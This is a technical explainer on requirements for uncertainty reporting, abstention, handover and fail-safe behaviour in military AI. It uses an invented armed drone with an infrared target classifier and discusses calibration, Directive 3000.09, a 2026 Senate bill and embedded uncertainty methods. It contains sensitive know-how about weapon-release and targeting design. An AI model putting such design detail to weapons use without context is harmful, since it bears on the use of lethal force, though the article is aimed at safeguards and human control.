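# Requirements for uncertainty reporting, abstention and fail-safe behavior in military AI

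## What it means for a military AI system to be unsure, to decline and to fail safely

Requirements for uncertainty reporting, abstention and fail-safe behavior specify what a military AI system should do when it cannot do its normal job. For example, an image may be too poor to support any answer, an object may be of a kind missing from the training data, or a component may break in flight. The buyer has to decide this in advance because the people who could otherwise improvise may be far away, busy or out of radio contact.

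Many such systems perform some version of automatic target recognition, in which software finds objects of interest in sensor images and names them. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2025), a review of the field focused on imaging radar, calls the finding "detection" and the naming "classification". Infrared images require the same two steps, and the steps can go wrong separately. For example, software can correctly detect a vehicle at the edge of a wood but misclassify it.

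### An invented aircraft

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, an uncrewed aircraft patrols with an infrared camera. An onboard classifier labels each vehicle as an armored vehicle, a military truck or a civilian vehicle. Half the vehicles in the classifier's test set are armored. The aircraft makes 600 detections an hour, and the one operator supervising it from the ground needs 20 seconds to judge an image. The aircraft may release a weapon only after the operator approves, and the radio link can fail.

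At 20 seconds per image, the operator can judge at most 180 images an hour, or 30 percent of what the aircraft detects. Reaching that rate would mean taking no breaks and doing no other work, such as approving weapon releases. The classifier has to sort the other 70 percent alone.

Two outcomes are bad. One is an unintended engagement, the use of force against a target that the commander or operator did not intend. The other is a lost mission, in which the armored vehicles get through. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, rules out curing the first by never engaging at all. (In 2026 the White House ordered an update of the directive, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026).)

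### From an image to a score

The classifier is a neural network, made up of layers of simple computing units. Each unit combines numbers from the previous layer and passes on the result. Developers train the network on labeled images, adjusting the strength of the connections between units until the outputs mostly match the labels. In use, the network takes an image's pixel values as input, and its last layer produces one raw number per class, which can be any size.

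Suppose the raw numbers for one vehicle are 2.0 for armored vehicle, 1.2 for military truck and 0.1 for civilian vehicle. The softmax function raises *e* (about 2.718) to each of these numbers and divides each of the resulting powers by the sum of all three. The results are 0.63, 0.28 and 0.09, which add up to 1. The classifier's answer is the class with the largest share, armored vehicle. Its confidence score, the number between 0 and 1 that it attaches to its answer, is 0.63.

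### Why 0.9 need not mean nine in ten

An operator will naturally read 0.63 as a 63 percent chance that the vehicle is armored, which is correct only if the classifier is well calibrated. In a well-calibrated classifier, confidence scores match accuracy, so nine in ten answers scored 0.9 are right. Softmax does not ensure this. Doubling the three raw numbers raises the score for armored vehicle from 0.63 to 0.82. Doing this for every image would change the confidence scores without changing any answers, so accuracy would stay the same.

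Ordinary training pushes the raw numbers in this direction. The usual penalty for a training image is the negative logarithm of the correct class's score, so a score of 0.63 gives a penalty of 0.46 and a score of 0.82 gives 0.20. Once the network classifies its training images correctly, larger raw numbers still lower the penalty, but on new images they can raise the scores of wrong answers as well as right ones. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) reports that overconfidence is usually explained in a similar way, by models being large enough to memorize their training data and drive the scores up.

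*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) credits Guo and colleagues with establishing that modern deep networks are much more overconfident than earlier designs. It also cites later findings that vision transformers, a newer family of image networks, tend to be better calibrated than older convolutional networks on data like their training data, and that a large number of parameters is not the only cause of overconfidence. It is therefore sensible to expect a classifier to be overconfident, but this is not certain and has to be measured for each model.

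Even a good measurement holds only for the conditions under which it was made. Those should be the specified operating conditions, meaning the sensors, weather, terrain, targets and countermeasures for which the buyer requires performance and the testers check it. A distribution shift is a difference between the data from training and testing and the data in use. One simple shift is a change in the base rate, which is how common a class is among the objects the system meets. If half the test vehicles are armored but nearly all the traffic on a road is civilian, the answer "armored vehicle" will be wrong more often on that road than in testing, even at the same score.

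An unknown object, one that belongs to none of the classes in the training data, is a harder case. The three scores must add up to 1, so a network that was never trained on farm machinery has to score a combine harvester as some mixture of armored vehicle, truck and civilian vehicle. One of those classes can still get a high score. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) tested a network trained on handwritten digits with pictures of clothing, and its uncertainty was very low for some of them.

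Errors can also occur well inside the specified conditions, not only near their edges. Engineers can state an aircraft's performance envelope as ranges of altitude, speed and weather, and its behavior inside that envelope mostly changes smoothly. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that learned models can behave differently. A tiny change in the input may flip the output, and failures can be scattered through the whole range of conditions, so a buyer can learn little about them from a good average score.

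### Ambiguous input, missing knowledge and broken parts

Researchers commonly divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. At long range, an armored vehicle and a truck may produce the same blur in a thermal image, and training on more such images will not help the network tell them apart. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. If the training set included only a few trucks with improvised armor, the network had little chance to learn what they look like, and more examples would help.

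Uncertainty caused by an ambiguous image and uncertainty caused by gaps in what the model has learned, called epistemic uncertainty, can produce the same score. Suppose developers train ten copies of a network from different random starting points to classify images as armored vehicle or truck. For one image, all ten copies give each class a score of 0.5. For another, five copies give armored vehicle a score of 1 and five give truck a score of 1. The average is 0.5 for each class in both cases. Entropy, a measure of how evenly the scores are spread over the classes, is 1 bit for either average. But each copy's own scores have an entropy of 1 bit on the first image and 0 on the second. The standard calculation of epistemic uncertainty subtracts the copies' mean entropy from the entropy of their average. The result is 0 bits for the first image, where every copy scores the two classes equally,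 and 1 bit for the second, where half the copies choose one class and half choose the other.

This separation is neat but should not be relied on too heavily. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out that the remainder is only an estimate of the uncertainty that more data would remove, and that the estimate can be badly off. They also find that researchers use both "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several different quantities. The boundary between the two also depends on the set-up. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses the example of a coin toss, which is pure chance until someone measures the coin's motion precisely enough to predict the result. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only for a given set of measurements, so measuring additional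 quantities can reduce it.

For the aircraft, that means a smudge may be impossible to identify in a single frame but easy after a closer pass. A closer pass helps much less for the truck with improvised armor, because even a sharp picture shows something the classifier has hardly been trained on. A requirement is easier to defend if it names the expected remedy, such as a second look or a person's judgment, than if it limits "epistemic uncertainty", a figure that depends on who calculates it and how.

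A hardware or sensor fault is different from an uncertain classification. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) adopts the car industry's definition of a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a component to fail. If the infrared sensor loses its cooling, its images wash out, but the classifier may keep producing scores as high as before. An aircraft with no faults will still produce doubtful scores every hour of the patrol. The car industry has separate standards for the two problems, ISO 26262 for faults and ISO 21448 for systems that work as their designers intended but are still not good enough. A military program needs requirements for both, because a check for faults will not catch a classifier that is working as designed but is wrong.

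Sources disagree on whether a fault causes an error or results from one. Stolte and colleagues define a fault as a possible cause of an error, while *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows a software standard that defines a fault as the manifestation of an error. A contract that borrows from both should state which definition it uses.

### Report, abstain, hand over or enter a safe state

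The mildest response to uncertainty is to report it. The system gives its answer with a confidence score and leaves the reader to decide what to do.

Abstention goes further than reporting uncertainty, in that the system gives no classification when it is too unsure, typically because the score falls below a threshold. Coverage is the share of cases that the system classifies itself, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. If the aircraft classifies 420 of its 600 detections and gets 21 of those wrong, coverage is 70 percent and selective risk is 5 percent. A requirement has to specify both, because a supplier who must meet only the selective risk can tune the system to decline everything except the easiest images.

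Handover is the transfer of control or of a decision from the system to an operator. It is called deferral when the system abstains and passes the case to a person to decide. Every handover has a time budget, which runs from the detection of a problem to the last moment when a response still helps. This budget must cover the transmission of the image, any wait in the queue and the operator's 20 seconds.

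The last response is to enter a safe state, which is defined for each mission phase and used when the system cannot continue as intended. A run-time monitor, a separate component that watches the system in operation, can trigger the change. The Department of Defense guidebook describes a related arrangement in which a decision module checks, for each input, whether the learned model is dependable. If it is not, the module switches to a less capable but more predictable alternative, which can be a human operator.

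### Fail-safe and fail-operational design

After a fault, engineers want to know whether the system is still safe and still does its job. Stolte and colleagues call a system fail-safe if it stops doing its job and moves to a well-defined condition that keeps it safe. A fail-operational system stays safe and keeps performing at least as well as its specification requires of a fault-free system. A fail-degraded system also stays safe and keeps working, but performs below that level.

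Fail-safe design suits weapon release. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a paper on the Large Hadron Collider, describes stopping a hazardous operation by withdrawing the permit for it. On an armed aircraft, this would mean that the weapon release stays locked unless a valid approval is present, including when the radio or computer fails. Flight cannot work that way, because shutting off the engine whenever the system is unsure would bring the aircraft down. The aircraft therefore needs fail-safe design for its weapon and fail-operational, or at least fail-degraded, design for its flight controls.

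Writers disagree on what counts as fail-operational. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) applies the term to a drone that switches from six-rotor to four-rotor control or returns to base after a hardware fault, because the drone remains under control. By the stricter definitions, flying with less than the required performance is fail-degraded, and returning to base abandons the mission. A supplier could therefore meet a "fail-operational" requirement that leaves the term undefined with either behavior.

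The label also needs a list of the faults it covers. Stolte and colleagues apply each term to a specific combination of faults, and a single combination outside the list invalidates a claim about the whole system. An aircraft that is fail-safe when it loses its radio link may not be fail-safe when it loses the link and satellite navigation at the same time.

"Safe" also needs a careful definition. A self-driving car in difficulty can stop on the road shoulder, which *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses as its standard example of what the car industry calls a minimal risk condition. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), which deals with remotely driven vehicles, distinguishes this condition from a safe state, because a vehicle that reaches it may still carry more risk than anyone has accepted. An armed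 aircraft has no equivalent place to stop.

### One ambiguous detection

Go back to the vehicle with the scores 0.63, 0.28 and 0.09. It stands half under trees, several kilometers off, with a warm engine.

When the aircraft reports "armored vehicle, 0.63", the operator has reason to hesitate. If training had made the raw scores behind that number four times as large, the screen would show 0.96. Because the image is blurred and others are waiting, the number may well determine whether the operator approves an engagement. If the vehicle is a farm truck, the result is an unintended engagement that a human approved. Scores that are too low also cause harm. An operator who keeps seeing real armored vehicles marked 0.4 will start to skip them and miss real targets.

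With any abstention threshold above 0.63, the system withholds the label. With a lower one, it marks the vehicle on the map as armored, and whoever plans the next strike may accept that label without question. But a higher threshold also sends more images to the operator for review. If the system declines 40 percent of its detections, the operator receives 240 images an hour and can clear 180. After one hour, 60 images are waiting, and the newest will wait 20 minutes. By then a vehicle moving at 40 kilometers an hour has gone 13 kilometers, and the mission has failed even though the system classified nothing incorrectly.

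Even if the image reaches the operator in time, a person who sees only the same blurred crop may do no better than the classifier did, so the operator needs a way to ask for a closer pass. The approval must also stay tied to the right vehicle. If the tracking software jumps to a bus on the same road during those 20 seconds, the operator can correctly identify an armored vehicle, approve the strike, and have the weapon released at the bus.

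Now the link drops before the operator has answered. In this phase, a reasonable safe state would be to lock the weapon and circle while the radio tries to reconnect. If the designers treat silence or an approval for an earlier target as consent, the aircraft can attack something that nobody approved. If they make the aircraft fly home after every two-second dropout, it will spend much of its patrol in transit, and the vehicle under the trees can leave in the meantime.

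## Writing a requirement that can be tested

If a contract does not specify what an aircraft does when its radio link drops, the supplier's programmers will decide. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 limits their choice by requiring a weapon to complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intend. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input" before continuing.

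Suppose the operator approves a strike on the vehicle under the trees, but only inside a marked area and within five minutes. If the vehicle drives out of the area, the aircraft can call off the strike or request new instructions from the operator. If the link is also down, the aircraft cannot reach the operator and must call off the strike.

This duty to stop or ask also applies to semi-autonomous weapons. The aircraft is semi-autonomous because its software finds and labels vehicles but the operator selects the targets, so it does not need the senior review that most autonomous weapons need. If the designers added a mode in which it attacked without approval whenever the link was down, it would count as autonomous. Three senior officials would then have to approve it before formal development, and three before fielding.

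The directive also contains the department's principle that AI be "governable". Engineers must build AI that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and it must be possible to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The department assigns two senior officials to write "concrete, testable requirements" for this and its other AI principles, so it evidently does not regard the principles as testable on their own. The directive does not require a confidence score. Its closest requirement is for "transparent feedback on system status", so a buyer who wants scores has to ask for them.

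The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) separates what projects "must" do from what they "should" do. They must set performance targets for a stated operating context and demonstrate them with a level of confidence that matches the risk. They must also define a response to reasonably expected inputs from outside the intended design, and show that the AI behaves safely when it receives them. Measures of uncertainty are only a "should". A project could therefore comply with a classifier that reports no confidence, but it would still have to define what happens when the camera sees an input outside the design, such as a combine harvester on farmland. The ministry describes much of the document as an aim, and it lets projects that fall short plan a route to compliance.

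### The directive and the Senate bill in 2026

On June 5, 2026, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 gave the Pentagon until September 3 to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that, according to the CSIS paper *Defining Autonomy*. News coverage up to early December showed no published revision, so the 2023 text still applies for now, though a program should check for a newer version before it signs anything.

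A week after the memorandum, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the department would reduce the risks of any revision that sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited human judgment over the use of force. A buyer is safer copying the duty to stop or ask into the contract in full, because if the contract only cites the directive, the two sides may later disagree about which version they meant.

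Under the directive's review rules, officials must verify both that the weapon was designed to keep within its limits and that it will stop or ask if it cannot. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026), a Senate bill, significantly changes this duty by joining the two requirements with "or". The option to stop or ask applies only "if not designed as described", that is, if the designers did not build the weapon to keep within its limits.

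This is weaker if read literally. An aircraft designed to finish every strike inside the marked area would satisfy the clause even if it had no planned response to a vehicle driving out of that area. The wording may be a drafting slip, and other clauses partly make up for it. Reviewers would still have to verify that the design minimizes the probability and consequences of failures, and operators would still need a means of deactivating the weapon. But an operator cannot deactivate an aircraft after losing the communications link, and that is when it is most important for the aircraft to stop by itself.

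The Coons and Reed bill is stricter in another respect, because it applies the review to AI capabilities as well as to autonomous weapons, so it would probably cover the aircraft's classifier. Each verification would also expire after three years. CSIS likewise argues that rules should treat target-selection software as a weapon system in its own right.

A Senate panel has approved rules in this area, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (July 2026). The panel's approval does not make the rules law or show that the Coons-Reed wording survived. Until Congress settles the text, a buyer loses nothing by keeping the directive's stronger version, which requires the weapon to have both the design limits and the ability to stop or ask.

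### Why vague wording cannot be tested

To test a classifier's confidence scores, a tester needs to know which images to use and how closely the scores must match the classifier's accuracy. The requirement "The system shall report its confidence" specifies neither, so a classifier could meet it by attaching 0.99 to every answer or by picking its scores at random.

The requirement "The system shall fail safely" is too vague to test. The Department of Defense's definition of failure covers causes as different as coding errors, jamming, decoys and operator mistakes, and the requirement doesn't define "safely." An aircraft could pass by flying home after every two-second dropout, or by locking its weapon and circling until it ran out of fuel.

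Adding detail to a requirement does not necessarily help. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of engineers who want a robot arm to avoid objects while it picks up a tool. They may write both "the arm shall not contact objects" and "the arm shall grasp the tool", which contradict each other. If they list the objects to avoid, the requirement allows the arm to hit anything not on the list. Or they may give up and keep only the most general statement, which leaves the designer to guess what is required.

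A requirement to abstain on "the unknown objects in Annex B" would have the same gap as the list of objects for the arm. The supplier could train the classifier to reject the combine harvesters in the annex but not excavators, which the annex does not list.

The guidebook also points out that military plans leave much unsaid because people can fill in the rest. A pilot approved to strike an armored vehicle knows without being told that the approval does not extend to the bus behind it, but the software's designers need that limit in writing.

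### The parts of a testable requirement

A requirement can be tested if it specifies the operating conditions, a trigger, a response, a time limit, a permitted failure rate and a verification method.

The operating conditions should include the mix of objects as well as the weather and terrain, because error rates depend on the base rate. The UK Ministry of Defence makes this binding by mandating that high-level requirements describe the operating context, including how the training and test data are distributed.

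The trigger has to be an event that a tester can produce or observe, such as "when the score is below the threshold" rather than "when uncertain". The response also has to be visible from outside, such as a locked weapon or an image on the operator's screen. A requirement needs both a trigger and a response because, as the Department of Defense's guidebook explains, a behavior that is right in one situation is often wrong in another. For example, flying home is sensible after a long loss of the link but wasteful after a short one.

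The time limit should start from a moment recorded in a log that both sides can read. A permitted failure rate of zero is rarely realistic because, as the UK Ministry of Defence acknowledges, nobody can guarantee that AI will behave without error, even in the conditions it was designed for.

The ministry also recommends that every requirement state how the project will demonstrate it. The buyer should choose the method together with the failure rate, because a low rate takes many trials to prove. Suppose a requirement allows the aircraft to fail to lock its weapon in at most 1 of every 1,000 link losses. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials would be 0.999 to the power *n*, which drops below 5 percent at 2,995 trials. A test bench can run that many, but a flight test program almost certainly cannot.

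### Three requirements rewritten

The aircraft and the numbers below are invented. All three requirements apply under the same operating conditions. The aircraft uses its own infrared camera, by day or night, without rain or fog, over farmland and the edges of woods. Each vehicle is up to 6 kilometers away and up to half hidden. Some vehicles have camouflage nets, and half are armored.

The vague version of the first is "The system shall report its confidence."

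> For 99 percent of detections, the classifier shall output a label and a confidence score within half a second. Testers shall group the answers by confidence score into bands 0.1 wide. In every band with at least 500 answers, the average score and the share of correct answers shall differ by no more than 5 percentage points. Testers shall check this on 10,000 images that the supplier has never seen.

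A classifier that scores everything 0.99 now fails unless at least 94 percent of its answers are right. The 5-point margin is a placeholder, since choosing a calibration threshold requires some statistical analysis.

The second begins as "The system shall refer uncertain detections to the operator."

> When the confidence score is below a threshold that the supplier fixed before the test, the system shall give no label and put the image in the operator's queue within 3 seconds. At 600 detections an hour, it shall refer no more than 180 to the operator in any hour. No more than 5 percent of the labels it gives shall be wrong. Testers shall check these requirements by replaying 20 hours of patrol recordings from places the supplier has not seen.

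The buyer specifies the required results and leaves the threshold to the supplier. The Department of Defense's guidebook advises this approach: specify what a system should do, not how, unless the "how" matters. A real contract should set a lower limit on referrals, because referring 180 images an hour takes up all of the operator's time. It should also set a separate, much lower limit on civilian vehicles marked as armored, because otherwise the wrong labels could all be of this kind.

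The last vague sentence is "The system shall fail safely if it loses its link."

> If the aircraft is on patrol, has not yet released its weapon, and has received no valid message from the ground for 2 seconds, it shall cancel any approval and lock the weapon within half a second, then circle inside its assigned area. If the link has not returned after 10 minutes, the aircraft shall fly to its recovery point. It shall fail to cancel or lock in no more than 1 of every 1,000 link losses. Testers shall demonstrate this rate with 95 percent confidence on a test bench that uses the real flight computer, and check the whole sequence in 20 flights.

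The aircraft locks weapon release quickly because, after a short dropout, the operator only has to approve the strike again. It waits before flying home because leaving may cause the mission to fail. The wording also settles a conflict with a separate requirement to "complete all approved engagements", which would otherwise require the aircraft to carry out a strike approved one second before the link failed. The guidebook recommends checking requirements against each other for contradictions like this. A weapon that has already left the aircraft needs a different requirement, since locking the release then has no effect.

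### Dividing the duties

Each response also needs an owner. The Department of Defense's guidebook advises buyers to define which decisions belong to the autonomous system, and to set out the responsibilities and interfaces between the autonomy, run-time assurance and fault management. Run-time assurance is the work of the run-time monitor. Fault management is the software that finds broken parts and works around them. On the aircraft, the duties could look like this:

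| Part of the system | What it detects or receives | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | A low score on one image | Withhold the label and refer the image |
| Run-time monitor | A silent link, or weather outside the specified operating conditions | Start the change to the safe state, or switch off labeling |
| Fault management | A broken part, such as a camera that has lost its cooling | Alert the monitor and try to restore the part |
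| Operator | A referred image or an alert | Judge the image, ask for a closer pass, approve or refuse a strike |

The classifier's scores may not show that the camera has lost its cooling, so fault management has to detect the failure from a temperature reading and alert the monitor, which then switches off labeling. If the monitor instead made the classifier abstain on every image, the operator would receive 600 referrals an hour. A single alert that labeling is off would be more useful.

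The interfaces can fail even when each part works correctly. Suppose fault management responds to a silent link by restarting the radio every minute, and each restart resets the monitor's clock. The clock never reaches 10 minutes, and the aircraft circles until its fuel runs low. To prevent this, the contract should specify how the timing works by stating which part keeps the clock and what may reset it. It should also require the weapon lock to work when the classifier's computer has crashed.

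The operator's duties are harder to put in a contract, because the supplier cannot promise how fast someone else's staff will work. The UK Ministry of Defence requires projects to analyze how functions divide between people and AI in every mode of operation, so that a human remains accountable throughout. The US guidebook recommends documenting assumed operational constraints. The aircraft's contract should record the assumption that operators need 20 seconds per image. If they need 30 seconds, they can judge only 120 images an hour. A system that refers 180 an hour would still meet its requirement, but 60 of those images would go unjudged.

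### Designing to the test

A drawback of precise requirements is that the supplier knows exactly what to aim for. A team that must keep wrong labels under 5 percent may tune the classifier to images like the ones it expects in the test and stop improving it once the error rate reaches 4.9 percent. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that it is tempting to optimize AI for its training and test data, and that gaps in those data can then determine how well the AI performs in operation.

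A vague requirement such as "shall report its confidence" does not remove the temptation to do only enough to pass, because it lets the supplier choose the test as well. A supplier that stops improving the system at 4.9 percent errors, just under the limit, has legitimately met the requirement. The Department of Defense's guidebook recommends that requirements reflect the minimum capability needed, so if 4.9 percent is too many errors, the buyer set the wrong limit.

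The more serious problem is that suppliers may tune a system to the images they expect in the test. The usual solution is to publish the requirement but keep the test images secret. British projects must keep training, test and verification data separate. The ministry also recommends collecting the verification data independently where possible, with cases inside, at and beyond the limits of the operating conditions. A supplier that fails and tries again has learned something about the secret images, so each new attempt needs some new ones.

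It also helps to write requirements so that each one closes loopholes in the others. Suppose a classifier is right on 85 percent of detections and gives every answer a score of 0.85. It meets the confidence requirement perfectly, but its scores cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. It fails the referral requirement at any threshold, because it labels everything and gets 15 percent wrong if the threshold is below 0.85, and refers all 600 images if the threshold is higher.

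None of this covers situations that nobody thought of. The guidebook says that the details of what an autonomous system will encounter are unknown when people write its requirements, and it advises leaving room for undocumented failure modes. The aircraft's buyer could add a default requirement that if the aircraft loses any function before weapon release, and no other requirement covers that loss, it locks its weapon and alerts the operator. Testers could then test the default with faults they invent after the supplier has frozen the design, so the supplier would have to make it work for faults in general. The supplier might also make the aircraft lock its weapon over trivial faults, so the buyer should limit false alarms too.

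Such defaults are best settled early because, under Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense may require a new operational test of the whole system after a change in how it moves between operating states.

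## Choosing how the system estimates its uncertainty on embedded hardware

The aircraft's contract specifies how closely confidence scores must match accuracy but lets the supplier choose the method. Some methods need much more computing than others, and an aircraft has little space, power and cooling to spare for its computer. The TAID Working Group's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a European document, advises making uncertainty estimation a requirement while the system is still a prototype, so that developers do not postpone it to acceptance testing or leave it out.

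### The time available for one image

Suppose one pass through the aircraft's classifier takes 20 milliseconds and the camera delivers a frame every 33 milliseconds. A single pass then finishes 13 milliseconds before the next frame arrives. Running five networks one after another takes 100 milliseconds, or about three frames, and running twenty passes takes 400 milliseconds, or about twelve frames, so neither method can produce a new score for a vehicle in every frame.

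The contract allows half a second per detection, though, and at 600 detections an hour the aircraft makes one every six seconds on average. For a lone vehicle, even twenty passes meet the limit if the rest of the software takes less than 100 milliseconds. But if a convoy of ten vehicles comes into view at once, five networks take 1 second and twenty passes take 4, so the last vehicles get their scores too late. A single pass per vehicle takes 0.2 seconds for all ten. The supplier should show that the method keeps up in the busiest scene the specified operating conditions allow.

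### Correcting the softmax score

The raw softmax score costs nothing extra, because the network computes it anyway, but it need not match accuracy.

Temperature scaling corrects the score after training. It divides every raw number *z* by the same constant *T*, the temperature, before applying softmax:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Here *p*ₖ is the corrected score for class *k*, and the sum runs over all classes. Developers choose the *T* that gives the lowest average penalty on the correct class, using labeled images kept out of training. Suppose training has inflated the raw numbers for the vehicle under the trees to 8.0, 4.8 and 0.4, and the screen shows 0.96. Dividing by *T* = 4 reduces them to 2.0, 1.2 and 0.1, and the score drops to 0.63. The system still picks the same class, and the extra division takes almost no time.

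Temperature scaling's weakness is that it applies the same temperature to every image. *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* (Gharoun, Khorshidi et al., 2025) criticizes most corrections of this kind for treating all predictions alike, however likely each is to be wrong. If an image of a combine harvester produces the same raw outputs as an image of an armored vehicle, both get the same corrected confidence score.

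### Running several passes

Monte Carlo dropout estimates epistemic uncertainty from the disagreement between several passes through one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step, which helps prevent the network from memorizing its training images. Developers normally turn it off after training. In Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on, run the same image perhaps twenty times with different units off, and average the scores.

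Monte Carlo dropout needs the memory of only one network, and developers can often add it to a network they have already trained. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) warns that the method often underestimates epistemic uncertainty and that the result depends on the dropout rate. Too few forward passes also make the estimate unreliable. In *Accelerated Execution of Bayesian Neural Networks using a Single Probabilistic Forward Pass*, Klein, Selker and colleagues (2025) used 30 samples for a related method and described that as the lower end of what the related method needs.

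A deep ensemble consists of separately trained networks whose scores the system averages. Each member needs its own training run, storage and forward pass. A network with 25 million weights takes up 100 megabytes at 32 bits per weight, so five networks take up 500. The aircraft could save time by running a different member on each successive frame, which would finish all five in about 150 milliseconds. But the vehicle's image changes from frame to frame, so some of the disagreement among members would come from those changes.

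Designers can also repeat only part of a network. *GroupEnsemble* (2026) compares uncertainty methods for an object detector on street scenes. The plain detector took 10.7 milliseconds, the dropout version 18.4 and the ensemble 53.4. Their calibration errors, the average gaps between scores and accuracy, were 11.8, 10.9 and 9.8 percent respectively. All three were worse calibrated in fog, with errors of 17.1, 14.6 and 12.1 percent. The ensemble was the best calibrated in both conditions but took five times as long as the plain detector.

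### Estimating uncertainty in one pass

A last-layer Laplace approximation treats only the weights in the network's final layer as uncertain. After training, developers calculate the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply it rises as those weights move away from their trained values. Where the loss rises slowly, many other values would fit the data about as well, so the weights are less certain. The method represents this uncertainty as a Gaussian distribution centered on the trained weights, with the inverse of the curvature as its covariance.

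For a new image, this distribution gives each raw number *z*ₖ a variance *v*ₖ. A common approximation divides *z*ₖ by √(1 + π*v*ₖ/8) before softmax. If the variance is 7.6 for all three classes, the divisor is 2, and a score of 0.63 drops to 0.49. If the variance is close to zero, the score stays at 0.63. The divisor acts like a temperature that differs from image to image.

The method adds little computation. A final layer with 512 inputs and three outputs has 1,536 weights, and their full covariance matrix takes about 9 megabytes. But the method cannot correct mistakes in earlier layers. If those layers map a combine harvester to the same 512 numbers as a familiar armored vehicle, the variance stays low.

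Klein and colleagues tested a different method, in which the network carries a mean and a variance through its layers in a single pass. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, treating only the last layer as uncertain cut the delay from 1,025 milliseconds to 36 and barely changed the detection of unfamiliar images. AUROC, the chance that an unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a familiar one, went from 95.9 percent to 95.6. On the harder CINIC-10 set, the same change lowered AUROC from 78.3 percent to 60.2, where 50 percent is no better than guessing, and accuracy from 63.9 percent to 37.7. A supplier who proposes a last-layer method should therefore test it on the real task.

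Distance-based methods measure how far an image lies from the training data. One version, Deep SVDD, trains a small network *f* to map familiar images close to a fixed point *c*. The squared distance ‖*f*(*x*) − *c*‖² measures how unusual a new image *x* is. The aircraft could run this network first as a filter and skip the classifier for any image whose distance exceeds a threshold. If the filter takes 5 milliseconds and rejects a tenth of the images, and the classifier takes 20 milliseconds, the average time is 5 + 0.9 × 20 = 23 milliseconds. The classifier still needs a calibrated score, because a distance is not a probability. The filter may also accept an image with a familiar kind of blur that could show either an armored vehicle or a truck.

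*Robust Remote ECG Monitoring under Energy Constraints* (Ibrahim, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) compared this filter with dropout and ensembles on heart recordings, leaving one group of diseases out of training each time. The filter detected two of the omitted groups better than the other methods, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.69 for one. It did worse on the other two, with 0.66 against 0.74 for dropout on one. The best method evidently depends on how the unknown cases differ from the known ones, which a buyer of a military system can only partly predict.

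Evidential methods treat the network's outputs as amounts of evidence, one for each of *K* classes. Each amount, *e*ₖ, is zero or more. Adding 1 to *e*ₖ gives αₖ, and *S* is the sum of αₖ over all classes. The score for class *k* is αₖ/*S*, and the uncertainty is *K*/*S*. Suppose three classes have scores of 0.63, 0.28 and 0.09. With 27 units of evidence in total, *S* is 30 and the uncertainty is 0.1. With 9 units, *S* is 12 and the uncertainty is 0.25, although the scores are the same. In principle, the uncertainty value distinguishes a well-supported score of 0.63 from a poorly supported one.

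Extra outputs for estimating uncertainty add little delay. On a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots and drones, *Aleatoric Uncertainty from AI-based 6D Object Pose Predictors for Object-relative State Estimation* (2025) reports that outputs for measurement noise raised the delay from 106.73 to 107.43 milliseconds. It is unclear whether the extra number that evidential methods produce is useful. In *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation*, Suttorp, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) combined visible and thermal video of drones at 38 or more frames a second, with a calibration error of 5.7 percent. But a drone was in view in about 94 percent of the visible frames and 99 percent of the thermal ones, so the result is little evidence of how the method performs on empty scenes.

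In *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (Golovchits, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026), evidential training raised accuracy by 4.8 percentage points in one experiment, but in another it produced more false detections in thermal frames with no drone. The evidential uncertainty was no better at finding errors than the entropy of the ordinary scores, and among confident detections it was slightly worse at ranking errors than the detector's own score.

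### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction takes the scores of any classifier and returns a list of possible classes. The standard version works as follows:

1. Set aside *n* labeled images that played no part in training.
2. For each image, subtract the score of the correct class from 1. A large result means that the classifier did badly.
3. Choose an error rate α, sort the results from smallest to largest, and take the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it *q*.
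4. For a new image, list every class with a score of at least 1 − *q*.

With 999 images and α = 0.1, *q* is the 900th result. If that is 0.75, the list includes every class with a score of at least 0.25. The vehicle under the trees has scores of 0.63, 0.28 and 0.09, so its list is "armored vehicle or military truck". The system could treat a list with more than one class as a reason to abstain. In flight, it only has to compare three scores with a threshold.

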